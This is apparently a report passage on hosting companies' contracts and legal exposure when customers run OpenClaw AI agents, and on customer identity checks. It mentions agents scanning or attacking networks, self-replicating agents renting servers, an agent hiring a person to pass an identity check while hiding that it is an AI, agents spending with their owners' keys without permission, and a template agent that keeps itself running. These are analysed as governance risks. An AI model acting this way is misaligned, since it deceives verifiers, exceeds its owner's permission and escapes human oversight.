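None of these hosts defines how often a person must check an agent or how quickly they must be able to stop it. OpenClaw's half-hourly scheduled job runs 336 times a week. Reading the full record, at one minute per run, would take more than five and a half hours a week, so most owners will read a sample or nothing. The terms do not specify whether a weekly glance is enough for an agent that sorts email, or daily checks for one that spends money.

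A host also has little evidence of whether customers review what their agents do. Even a managed agent host, which can check that approval prompts are on, cannot tell whether the customer reads a request before approving it. OneClickClaw logs what people type over a remote connection, but those logs would not show whether anyone had reviewed a message that the agent sent on WhatsApp.

The oversight duty is therefore more useful after an incident than before one. It gives the host a reason to suspend a careless customer and can shift the cost of the incident to that customer. OneClickClaw's customers, for example, agree to cover its losses from claims arising from their failure to maintain appropriate oversight, to the extent the law allows.

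A host that wants supervision in advance could require things it can test, such as a spending limit, a named person who can stop the agent, and a phone number that someone answers within an hour. It could test the number by calling once a year. Advin's 24-hour deadline is closer to this approach than any of the clauses about meaningful oversight, although Advin doesn't mention AI.

### Resellers and the hosts above them

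Agento rents its infrastructure from Hetzner, and OneClickClaw rents servers from Webdock. In both cases, the upstream host's contract is with the reseller, so the reseller has to copy the upstream rules into its own contract with the customer. Agento does this by requiring customers to follow Hetzner's terms as well. It also treats anything that could lead to action against its infrastructure as a violation. If an Agento customer's agent scans a network, Hetzner can act against Agento, and Agento can close the customer's account.

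OneClickClaw reproduces Webdock's rules in its own terms, and where the two conflict, the stricter one applies. OneClickClaw's guide, *Infrastructure Terms*, compares the arrangement to a rented flat, where Webdock owns the building and OneClickClaw manages the flat. The guide allows customers to mine cryptocurrency under a separately negotiated agreement, but the full terms ban mining without mentioning an exception.

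The upstream host can also act without waiting for the reseller. Hoody warns that its suppliers may disconnect an address or a server, and that it will suspend a customer if they demand it, even if it disagrees. The customer may then have to satisfy a company they have no contract with before getting the server back.

Customers who rent Advin's servers through a reseller have less time to answer complaints, because the 24-hour deadline includes the time the reseller takes to forward them. If the reseller takes ten hours, the customer has 14 left. Advin may give resellers extra time if they say beforehand that they expect complaints, but it still expects them to monitor their customers. If there is too much abuse, Advin may act against the reseller's whole account, which could shut down dozens of harmless agents because of a few harmful ones.

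Some hosts restrict customers from passing on access to their services. Amazon's standard agreement forbids customers to resell its services, although they can build products on them for their own users. A customer who learns that one of those users has broken the rules must suspend that user's access immediately. Hoody requires written approval before customers give unrelated people command-line access or servers of their own.

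### Has any host banned agent software?

None of the 13 hosts in the table bans OpenClaw or agent software in general. The most recent of their policies took effect on 26 November 2026. The sample is small, and some small host may well have a ban, but the 13 include several budget hosts and three companies that compete with the largest cloud providers for this business. OneClickClaw even prohibits customers from using its servers for anything unrelated to OpenClaw.

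Amazon's and Google Cloud's acceptable use policies do not ban AI agents, although Forkast, a trade publication, refers to "hyperscaler bans" in an article on Cloudways (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). The phrase may refer to access to models. Google suspended some users' accounts over outside tools and later announced an automatic reversal for everyone affected. Such a suspension does not stop anyone from renting a server for an agent.

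### What the same companies advertise

Agento's website promises "AI agents that run 24/7 for your business", but its terms require the customer to monitor them. Taken literally, the terms require monitoring at all hours, although the advertisement suggests that customers can leave the agents unattended. Few small businesses have staff on duty overnight.

Infrastructure hosts market the freedom they give agents more directly. HostArmada advertises OpenClaw for "autonomous agent workflows" with full root access, and leaves the customer to manage the server. Hostinger's *8 best OpenClaw hosting providers in 2026* recommends the company's larger servers for running several agents at once. Contabo provides step-by-step installation instructions. Cloudzy offers an OpenClaw server with full administrator access and connections of up to 40 gigabits per second, twice the speed the DN42 agent planned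 for its scan. The summary in Cloudzy's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers malware, intrusion and spam but not AI.

Forkast presents Cloudways' service as a way to reduce the risk of running agents, partly because Cloudways checks software updates before customers receive them. Cloudways promises to install security patches, but it does not guarantee that any release is free of vulnerabilities, and it does not vet the third-party add-ons that customers install.

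Hetzner has the widest gap between the control it has and the responsibility it accepts. In July 2026, it described a private test of its own OpenClaw service. Hetzner supplies the server, the agent software, a hardened configuration and, by default, the model. Customers get no direct access to the file system. Yet the notice at the top of the page reads, "We have no control over or liability for their behavior." Few hosts have more control than Hetzner, which can change the settings, limit the model or stop the container, though it cannot predict what each agent will do.

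### What is known about enforcement

There is little public evidence of how hosts apply these rules to agents. No published account of the incidents at Amazon, Modal and Railway describes the host suspending a customer because of what an agent did. It is also not publicly known how often, if ever, Agento has terminated accounts because agents sent spam.

The contracts give hosts wide discretion over whether to act. DigitalOcean reserves the right to investigate violations but accepts no obligation to do so, and Hoody does not undertake to investigate every report. DigitalOcean may monitor more closely where it also runs the model, because its *Service Terms* allow manual and automated checks for harmful content on its AI platform. Those checks would not cover an agent that runs on a DigitalOcean server but uses another company's model.

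## What does the law require of a host?

Neither the EU nor the United States has a law specifically about hosts whose customers run AI agents, so older rules on internet companies, negligence and product safety apply. Under most of them, a host that knows nothing about an attack is fairly safe from liability. It is more exposed once it receives a good complaint, and a managed agent host is more exposed from the start.

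### The EU exemption for hosts

The main EU law is the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. It applies to any host that offers services to customers in the EU, wherever the host is based. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for information it stores at a customer's request if it does not know of illegal activity or content. If somebody claims damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once the host learns of the problem, it keeps this exemption only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it.

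A host that loses the exemption is liable only if the victim wins a claim under some other law, usually a member state's law on negligence.

Article 8 forbids any general duty on hosts to monitor what customers store or transmit, or to look for signs of illegal activity. A member state therefore could not make every VPS host search all its servers for misbehaving agents, though a court can order monitoring in a specific case. Hosts may still search voluntarily, and under Article 7 they don't lose the exemption just for doing so if they act diligently and in good faith. According to the preamble to the DSA, automated tools should make as few errors as possible. A host would therefore struggle to justify automatic suspensions by the detector in the earlier example, because most of its alerts were false.

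### Complaints and official orders

Article 16 of the DSA requires every host to offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. Even a one-owner business must do this, because the exceptions for small companies cover other duties. The complainant explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact electronic location and normally adds a name and email address. For an attack, the location would presumably be the server's IP address and the times of the attack.

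Such a notice gives the host actual knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Logs of someone entering a database with a stolen password probably meet that test, but logs of a port scan may not, because some scans are legitimate research.

The host must decide on the notice promptly and tell the complainant the result. If it suspends the customer, Article 17 requires it to explain why, and how to challenge the decision, by the time the suspension starts. Agento's threat to terminate customers without notice or appeal is hard to reconcile with this rule. The rule doesn't cover deceptive bulk advertising, so a host could cut off some spamming agents without an explanation. Under Article 18, a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must inform the police or a judicial authority. An agent's attack on a hospital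 could trigger that duty.

Articles 9 and 10 of the DSA cover official orders to act against specific illegal content or to provide information about a specific customer. The authority's power to issue these orders comes from other laws, but the DSA sets minimum standards for them and requires the host to report what it did in response. An Article 10 order covers only information the host has already collected, so a host that accepted a false name does not have to find the real one. A US proposal for identity checks by cloud companies is meant to address that gap.

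Separate EU rules on electronic evidence apply from 18 August 2026. They allow authorities in one member state to order a host in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can also order the host to preserve data for 60 days, which could prevent the routine deletion of logs from an agent's server.

A draft German law of April 2026 would let victims of online abuse ask a court to order a host to identify a user, preserve evidence or suspend an account, according to *European Digital Compliance*, a review by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The offences covered include defamation and stalking, so the law could help someone harassed by an AI agent.

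### Is an attack "information stored" by a customer?

These rules suit a defamatory web page better than an agent. The page is a file, and the harm stops when the host removes it. An agent's attack comes from a running program, and there may be no illegal file on the server. OpenClaw's code is lawful, and so was the DN42 operator's request for an index of the network.

Article 6 probably still applies. The DSA's preamble lists cloud computing and web hosting as examples of hosting, and *Who does the DSA apply to?*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, also includes cloud providers. Article 6 mentions illegal activity as well as illegal content, and the DSA's definition of illegal content includes information that is unlawful "in relation to an activity".

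However, the exemption covers only liability "for the information stored". A victim could argue that its claim is about the processor time and network connection the host supplied for the attack. The wording also requires a host to remove content, but doesn't cover how to end an activity.

A host might prefer to rely on Article 4, which exempts companies that merely transmit other people's information. Article 4 has no condition about knowledge, so a host that ignored complaints for months would be as protected as one that acted at once. A court would probably resist that result, because a VPS host runs the program as well as carrying its traffic. Classification under the DSA depends case by case on what each service technically does, and it is still unclear how courts will classify an agent's attack.

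### When a host has too much control

A judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union on 16 June 2026 makes the exemption less secure for managed agent hosts. One of the companies involved, Coyote System, runs a driving-assistance service that passes on users' reports of roadside police checks. According to the Court's press release, *Member States may require age verification for users of pornographic websites* (2026), a host must neither know of the information nor control it to keep the exemption. A company has control if its algorithm determines whether, how and in what order the information reaches others. Morrison Foerster point out that a company can lose the exemption without knowing about the illegal item, because knowledge and control are separate tests.

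An infrastructure host is unlikely to lose the hosting safe harbour through algorithmic control, since it does not select or rank what its customers store. Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* defines neutrality as a "technical, automatic and passive" role, and an infrastructure host's role is close to that. A victim could plausibly argue that a managed agent host does have control, because it chooses the agent's configuration and often its model.

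The host could reply that maintaining an agent is different from deciding what it does for each customer, and that the judgment concerned the distribution of users' reports. The Court was also interpreting the older e-Commerce Directive. The DSA largely copies that directive's exemption, but Morrison Foerster consider the judgment's effect on the DSA uncertain, because the DSA assumes that platforms with recommendation algorithms can still qualify for the exemption. Sousa (2026), in *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability*, expects the judgment to matter in cases with different facts.

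Regardless of the judgment, the exemption covers only information that the customer provides, which is a problem for managed agent hosts. Cloudways supplies its own instruction templates, so the exemption would not protect it if one of them caused the harm. If a host also supplies the model, a victim could argue that the attack commands came from the host's own service.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

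The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An infrastructure host is neither. Its customer is a deployer if they use the agent for a business, but not if they use it only to manage their private diary.

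A managed agent host may be a provider if, like the company behind Klaus, it sells OpenClaw under another name. Such a company could argue that it only distributes software others developed, but that argument becomes less convincing the more it changes the software and promotes its own brand. It would be a deployer only if it used an agent itself, for instance to answer support tickets.

Being the provider of an ordinary agent has limited consequences, because the strict duties on logging, human oversight and incident reporting apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

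The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. If an agent deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. This duty is relevant to agents like the one in Fudan University's *Interprets the Vision and Governance of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), which reportedly telephoned a restaurant to get its owner a table. But the rules do not specify what a host must do when an email-sorting agent attacks a stranger's server.

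### Product liability without negligence

The new EU Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. In technically complex cases, a court can presume the defect or the link.

A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the product's manufacturer, so a managed agent host could be one. The directive excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. That may protect OpenClaw's volunteers, but not a company that builds their code into a paid service. If an ordinary VPS works as intended, it is hard to argue that something a customer installed makes it defective. One-click images are less clear, since the host supplies the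 software but the customer runs it.

Companies that an agent attacks will get little from the directive, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive does not cover property used exclusively for work, or data used for work. Hugging Face could not have claimed under these rules, but a customer could if a defective managed agent deleted their family photographs. A contract could not exclude that claim, so Cloudways' clause making customers "solely responsible" would not protect the host.

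### Security and incident reports under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity duties for cloud companies, data centres and managed service providers. It generally applies to companies with at least 50 employees, or with more than €10 million in both turnover and assets, which leaves out many small agent hosts. Covered companies must control access to their systems, keep backups, prepare for incidents and check their suppliers' security.

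After a significant incident, a host must send the national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within a month of that notification. For a cloud company, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes counts as a significant incident.

These duties mainly concern the host's own service. If an agent took over a host's management system and locked out the host's staff, the host would have to report the incident. If a customer's agent attacked a third party while the host's systems worked normally, the host would probably not have to report it, although the victim might.

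The reporting rules may change. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* says the Commission consulted on incident reporting, among other subjects, before proposing a broader reform in November 2025. MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker* still listed that reform as a proposal in July 2026.

### The United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. If an agent publishes a defamatory article on its owner's website, the host generally isn't liable, even if it ignores a complaint. In 2015, a federal appeals court applied this rule to GoDaddy, which hosted a union's allegedly defamatory newsletters.

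Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property, and it covers only claims that treat the host as a publisher. If an agent breaks into a company's network, the company's claim would be about the intrusion, so the host could not count on Section 230. A host that supplies the model may also lose protection for the model's output, because Section 230 covers only information that comes from someone else. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 does not protect text generated by AI, but the Court has not ruled on this.

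#### Aiding a customer's wrongdoing

The Supreme Court has made it hard to hold a company liable for helping its customers break the law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack argued that social media companies had aided the group behind it by letting its supporters use their services. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack.

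On 25 March 2026, the Court took a similar approach to copyright in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were illegally downloading music, and a jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court reversed the verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is not liable just because it knew of the infringement. It must have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. A host that rents general-purpose servers does neither, but one that advertised servers for agents that copy films might do both.

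*Cox* applies only to copyright. In 2011, a federal appeals court upheld a copyright and trademark verdict against Akanoc Solutions, a California host that kept renting servers to sellers of counterfeit Louis Vuitton goods after repeated notices. *Cox* undermines the copyright part of that decision but does not directly affect the trademark part. So a host that ignores complaints about an agent selling counterfeit handbags may be at greater legal risk than one that ignores complaints about pirated music.

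Criminal liability is even less likely, because prosecutors would normally have to prove that the host meant to help with a crime. The main federal computer-crime law punishes people who break into computers intentionally, so if the agent attacked without anyone wanting it to, there may be no crime to aid.

#### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the host owed it a duty of care, failed in that duty and caused the damage. The duty is the hardest to show, because American courts do not usually require companies to protect strangers from their customers. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court noted that the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers who misuse a communication service. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

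A victim's best argument might be negligent entrustment, the rule that can make someone liable for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. A host that keeps renting a server to a customer after a convincing complaint is in a somewhat similar position. But applying the rule to servers would stretch it well beyond cars and guns, and a court might refuse. A managed agent host is easier to sue because the victim can blame the host's own work, such as an unsafe default setting.

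Since 1 January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This could affect a managed agent host but probably does not affect an infrastructure host.

Courts have decided very little about agents. In one of the closest cases, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could pursue a claim that Google had aided the company behind the Character.AI chatbot, partly by supplying cloud infrastructure. She also alleged that Google had much closer ties to that company than a host has to a VPS customer. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Responsibility is even less certain in disputes that cross borders. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, says "there is no precedent to follow" on who is responsible if an agent causes an international dispute.

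### Official guidance on OpenClaw

Several governments have issued advice on OpenClaw, most of it for users. On 10 March 2026, China's national cyber emergency centre warned about the software's weak default settings, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts" for users a day later. These include running the latest official version, limiting OpenClaw's exposure to the internet and giving it as few permissions as possible. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* adds that users should not switch off audit logs or deploy the software from an administrator account.

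The ministry's list is for users, but a second Chinese document addresses cloud companies directly. The emergency centre and the Cyber Security Association of China published it on 22 March, CGTN (2026) reported. It advises cloud companies to assess and harden the servers they offer. It also advises them to build in security safeguards and protect their supply chains and data, according to China Daily's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*. This advice is about making agents harder to hijack, and would do less to stop an operator who deliberately uses one to attack others.

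Singapore's guidance is for organisations that deploy agents. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, applies a national framework for governing agents to OpenClaw. After a break-in, organisations should rebuild the agent from a version they know is clean and include its stored memory in the recovery, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*. If the agent is managed, the host may be the only party able to do that. None of this advice binds a European or American host, but a court could use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

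### Example: a host waits three days

Suppose a customer's agent begins attacking an online shop on a Saturday. By 9 a.m. on Monday the shop has lost €12,000, and it sends the host a complaint with the server's address, the exact times and logs showing a break-in. The host, which only rents out the machine, does nothing until 9 a.m. on Thursday, when it suspends the server. By then the shop has lost another €6,000 a day, for a total of €30,000.

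In the EU, the host is very unlikely to owe anything for the first €12,000, because it did not know about the attack and had no general duty to look for it. Even if a court decided that Article 6 does not cover attacks, the shop would have to show that the host was negligent before anybody complained.

From Monday morning the host has actual knowledge, because the logs make the illegality clear. The DSA does not set a number of hours for acting "expeditiously". Three days might be reasonable for investigating a doubtful port scan, but it is hard to defend during a documented break-in that staff could stop in minutes. EU law on terrorist content gives hosts one hour to obey an official removal order, but that deadline does not apply to private complaints.

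If a court considered one day reasonable, the host could be liable for the €12,000 lost over the last two days. The shop would still need a claim under national law. In Germany, for example, ordinary negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial loss, so the shop would have a better chance if the agent had damaged its equipment. A regulator could also penalise the host for mishandling the notice, whether or not the shop sued.

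In the United States, the host would probably owe nothing for any of the five days. A claim that it aided the attack would almost certainly fail, because responding slowly is not conscious participation. Lawyers could argue either way about whether Section 230 applies and whether the complaint created a duty of care. The shop could try a negligent entrustment claim for the period after Monday morning, but it would have to ask the court to extend the law. No general federal rule would have required the host even to answer the complaint.

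The result could be different if the host had installed the agent and made a mistake, for example by leaving its control page open, and an intruder had then started the attack. The shop could sue over the faulty setup and claim the whole €30,000, because the fault existed before anyone complained. In the EU, the host would have to argue that it was still a neutral intermediary. In the United States, it would have to defend its own work, so the lack of a duty to control customers would help it much less.

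## Should hosts check who is renting the server?

The host in that example could stop the attack without knowing who had rented the server. But the shop would need a name to sue the customer, and other hosts would need one to avoid renting to the same person the next day. An identity check, often called "know your customer" or KYC, is meant to provide that name. In the incidents so far, a check would have changed little, because Amazon and Railway were dealing with genuine customers and OpenAI would pass any identity check.

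### From an email address to a passport

Checks range from a confirmation email, which takes seconds, to an examination of who owns a company, which can take days.

| Check | What it shows if the customer passes | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Link sent by email | Somebody, or some program, reads that mailbox | An agent can open a mailbox |
| Payment card | A bank issued the card to someone | Stolen card |
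| Code sent to a phone | The number works | Rented number |
| Identity document and live photo | A real person took part in the sign-up | Forgery, or a person paid to lend their name |
| Company records | Who officially controls the business | Shell company |

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes what a full company check might include. The host would collect proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner (anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it). It would then compare the answers with government registers and ask what the customer wants the computers for. A small customer, such as a two-person web agency, could easily spend more time providing this information than installing its agent.

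Most hosts already hold some identifying information about their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) looked at the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and found that the companies typically collect names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses. The policies also mention government-issued identity documents. But customers can falsify much of this information, and hosts that collect it have not necessarily verified it.

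Other hosts sell anonymity. BitLaunch's *What is OpenClaw/Clawdbot AI?* calls the software "an absolute dream for hackers" and invites readers to run it on a BitLaunch "anonymous VPS". If a host accepts cryptocurrency and asks for no other information, it may know only the address of the digital wallet used to pay. A customer can create a new wallet in seconds, without a bank.

### The American proposal

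The United States has considered compulsory checks since before AI agents were common. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed the White House's *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, an executive order about foreign hackers who rent American servers. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules, and the department published its draft on 29 January 2024 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

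The draft would require American infrastructure companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who might be training large AI models useful for cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from an order President Biden signed in 2023.

The Commerce Department's draft rule covers ordinary virtual private servers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* quotes its definition, which includes any service on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", and the law firm adds that this includes virtual servers that share one machine. The quoted definition has no minimum size, so a $5 server would count. But a managed agent host that gives customers no access to the operating system might fall outside it. The duty to check would then apply to the company that rents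 the machine to the managed host, and nobody would have to identify the person giving the agent instructions.

A host can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, companies would have to track every customer's identity and verify the foreign ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that American companies would also be responsible for making sure their foreign resellers had identification programmes.

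The hosting industry had until 29 April 2024 to comment on the proposed measures. ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the aim but argued that the measures would be ineffective in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). Much of the work would fall on small companies. Most members of i2Coalition, the industry's trade group, are small or medium-sized businesses, according to its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

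The proposal does not appear to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as "not yet enacted". Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

A different American rule with a know-your-customer element did take effect on 19 November 2026. It covers remote use of advanced chips by Chinese and certain other companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The self-replicating agent in the experiment by Air and colleagues needed one GPU at a time, and most OpenClaw agents need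 none.

### A case built for large training runs

Much of the academic argument for identity checks also concerns very large customers. Companies that train the most powerful AI models need thousands of specialised processors, and many rent them. The companies that supply them, which researchers call compute providers, are few and can see how much computing power each customer uses. Egan and Heim therefore proposed identity checks for customers who use about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4, which they estimated would cost roughly $50 million.

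Heim and colleagues developed the idea into four roles for compute providers: securing the machines, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and enforcing the rules. Governments already use airlines and banks in a similar way. Airlines verify passengers' identities and can refuse them boarding, and banks report suspicious payments. One of the paper's examples of enforcement is switching off an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a problem close to that of a self-replicating agent. But the paper also says that, without seeing the customer's code or data, a provider currently can't enforce rules against a particular model and can only close the account.

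In a footnote, Egan and Heim suggest that whoever obtains computing power should be a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI system could not acquire more for itself. Their proposed threshold would not achieve this, because an agent renting one GPU at $2 an hour would take about 2,850 years to spend $50 million.

The scheme's practicality also depends on the size of the customers it covers. A customer that spends tens of millions of dollars usually negotiates with a sales team, has its company documents ready and can easily afford a check. A VPS customer orders from a web page and expects a server within minutes. Egan and Heim's paper does not cover the use of computing power to run AI models rather than train them. They suggest combining their scheme with Trump's 2021 order, with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones for the largest. The light checks would apply to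 somebody renting a server for OpenClaw, but the paper does not say what they would involve.

### What could a check on a cheap server achieve?

The most useful thing a host could get from checking customers would be a person to contact. When an agent misbehaves, the host needs somebody who can explain what it was supposed to do, stop any copies running elsewhere and replace its keys. A working phone number is better for this than a passport scan. A verified name becomes more useful later, when a victim wants compensation or a court wants a witness.

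The deterrent effect of identity checks is harder to judge. Someone who plans to use an agent for fraud would prefer a host that doesn't know their name. But none of the well-documented cases involved a customer who intended harm, and careless customers don't expect to do anything they could be caught for.

A check could also obstruct an agent that tries to rent a server for itself. Having to confirm an email address would hardly slow it down. Having to provide an identity document and a live photo would be harder, although RepliBench's published scores do not show how often models passed such checks. An agent with some money could hire a person online to complete the check, perhaps without revealing that it was an AI.

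#### Stolen accounts

An identity check at sign-up cannot stop someone who takes over the account later. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes how criminals use hijacked cloud accounts to run AI models at the owners' expense. The victims included banks, retailers and transport companies, which would pass an identity check.

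Companies whose AI access was stolen have received bills as high as $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 requests to AI models in under eight hours and left the account owner with almost $1 million in charges. They were supplying Jet Night, an underground service that sells unlimited access to models for about $60 a month. Google's researchers think Jet Night can profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

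The thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. One group collected keys that programmers had accidentally published on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to trigger the owners' alerts. Another used a fake sign-up page to trick visitors into pasting text that contained an active access token. Such a token shows that its owner has already logged in, so the thieves didn't need the password or the second login step. Some thieves then created extra accounts to keep their access, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills.

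In several cases, thieves turned on AI services that had been off in the victim's account. A second check at that moment would have been more likely to catch them than the one at sign-up. If an account that has never used AI models or large servers orders them, the host could call the phone number it has on file and wait for the customer to confirm. The call would also catch an agent using its owner's key to place an order without the owner's permission.

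In most of these cases, thieves stole access to models from companies with large cloud accounts. A stolen key to a small VPS account is worth less, but a thief or an agent could still use it to order servers in the owner's name. If someone complained about one of those servers, the host would have a verified identity, but for the wrong person. Contacting the owner would still help, because the owner could cancel the key.

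#### Front persons, resellers and lax hosts

A criminal can get around an identity check by paying somebody else to sign up or by forming a company that hides its owner. Banks have struggled with both. Criminals also split large sums into deposits below the reporting threshold, which is called structuring. Egan and Heim expect customers to divide computing work in the same way. An agent's operator could rent one small server from each of ten hosts, and none of the hosts would see anything unusual.

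Hosts could compare their customer lists to find such patterns. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find out which names are on both lists without revealing the others. It works best if customers use the same name each time. American competition law may also limit what rival companies can share, though regulators have been lenient about companies exchanging cybersecurity warnings.

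Resellers weaken the check further, because a host that verifies a reseller learns nothing about the reseller's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns of the same problem under the November chip rule, where suppliers may need information about their customers' customers that existing contracts do not entitle them to. Getting that information would take a lot of legal work for a supplier with a few dozen large contracts, while a VPS host with hundreds of resellers would have to rely on other companies' checks and could at best sample them.

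Strict rules in one country may also lead customers to rent servers in another. Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential for this reason, even for training runs that only a few companies in the world can host, whereas thousands of companies sell cheap servers. The American draft would cover American companies and their foreign resellers, but not Hetzner, Contabo or OVHcloud when they rent out their own machines from Europe. Strict rules would still have some benefit if misusers gathered at a few lax hosts, because mail services and security companies could treat traffic from those hosts with more suspicion, though this would also hurt honest customers there.

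### Cost, privacy and speech

The host in the earlier made-up example has 100,000 servers, 50 of which are causing harm. If each server has a different customer who pays €4.50 a month, and an outside company charges €2 to verify a document, checking everyone would cost €200,000, nearly half a month's revenue. Even if the check kept out all 50 harmful customers, the host would have spent €4,000 on each. If 2% of the honest customers left because they did not want to upload a passport, the host would also lose about €108,000 a year in revenue.

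In November 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that identity checks for AI should stay narrow. Its main example is an AI company that has to monitor customers who do cybersecurity work, but most of the argument also applies to hosts. Cato compares such rules with American bank reporting, which it says cost $59 billion in one year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax authority.

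The comparison is weaker than it looks. The tax authority is only one of the agencies that use the reports, and the $59 billion is disputable. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $40.7 billion for American financial institutions in 2022. A host that only recorded names would also send the government far less than a bank does. But the figures show how a duty to report suspicious customers could grow if companies faced penalties for failing to report one. They would report every borderline case, including any unsupervised agent that makes thousands of connections.

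Cato's better argument is that only honest people answer the questions truthfully, so a check will "filter for candor, more so than criminality". A fraudster, for example, would upload somebody else's passport. The think tank would rather see heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger security tried first.

It also warns that records collected for a check become a target. In its example, the AI company's files would reveal which customers were testing which systems for weaknesses. A host's files would be less revealing, but 100,000 passport scans are valuable to thieves, and the testers who broke into GPU clouds for SemiAnalysis showed that some of these companies protect their systems poorly. Some customers could also be in physical danger. A person who criticizes their government from a rented server may be safe only as long as the host does not know who they are. Cato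 makes a similar point about journalists and security researchers, who may stop asking AI models sensitive questions if they know a record is being kept.

Supporters reply that a check need not be intrusive. Egan and Heim designed theirs so that the provider would not look at a customer's code or data, and they expect companies to already have most of the documents because banks ask for them too. This is convincing for a laboratory that rents 10,000 GPUs, but it does not answer the anonymous critic, who objects to giving a name at all.

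Both sides accept thorough checks when they are limited to a small group. Egan and Heim want them only for a few very large customers, and Cato accepts them for partners to whom an AI company gives early access to its most capable systems. A VPS host could apply the same principle by asking for documents only from customers who want GPUs, dozens of servers, an open mail port or permission to resell. If 2% of customers in the example wanted any of these, the checks would cost €4,000 instead of €200,000. Everyone else would confirm a phone number. Someone who planned to misuse one small server would get through, so the host would still depend on complaints to find them.

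### When the agent is the customer

All these checks rely on a person signing up. Since 30 April 2026, an agent has been able to open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription and buy a domain name (Cloudflare, 2026). The agent's owner first logs in to Stripe, a payments company, which confirms the owner's identity to Cloudflare. A person has to accept Cloudflare's terms, and the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one company. The same limit at Amazon would have prevented most of the DN42 agent's bill.

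Some services do not require a human customer. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes Conway Cloud, which in 2026 offered Linux servers and access to AI models with no account, identity check or human registration. Customers pay in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar. Conway also publishes a template for an agent called the Automaton, which checks its wallet at regular intervals, spends less when its balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Such an agent would only have to pay the host, not deceive it, to keep running.

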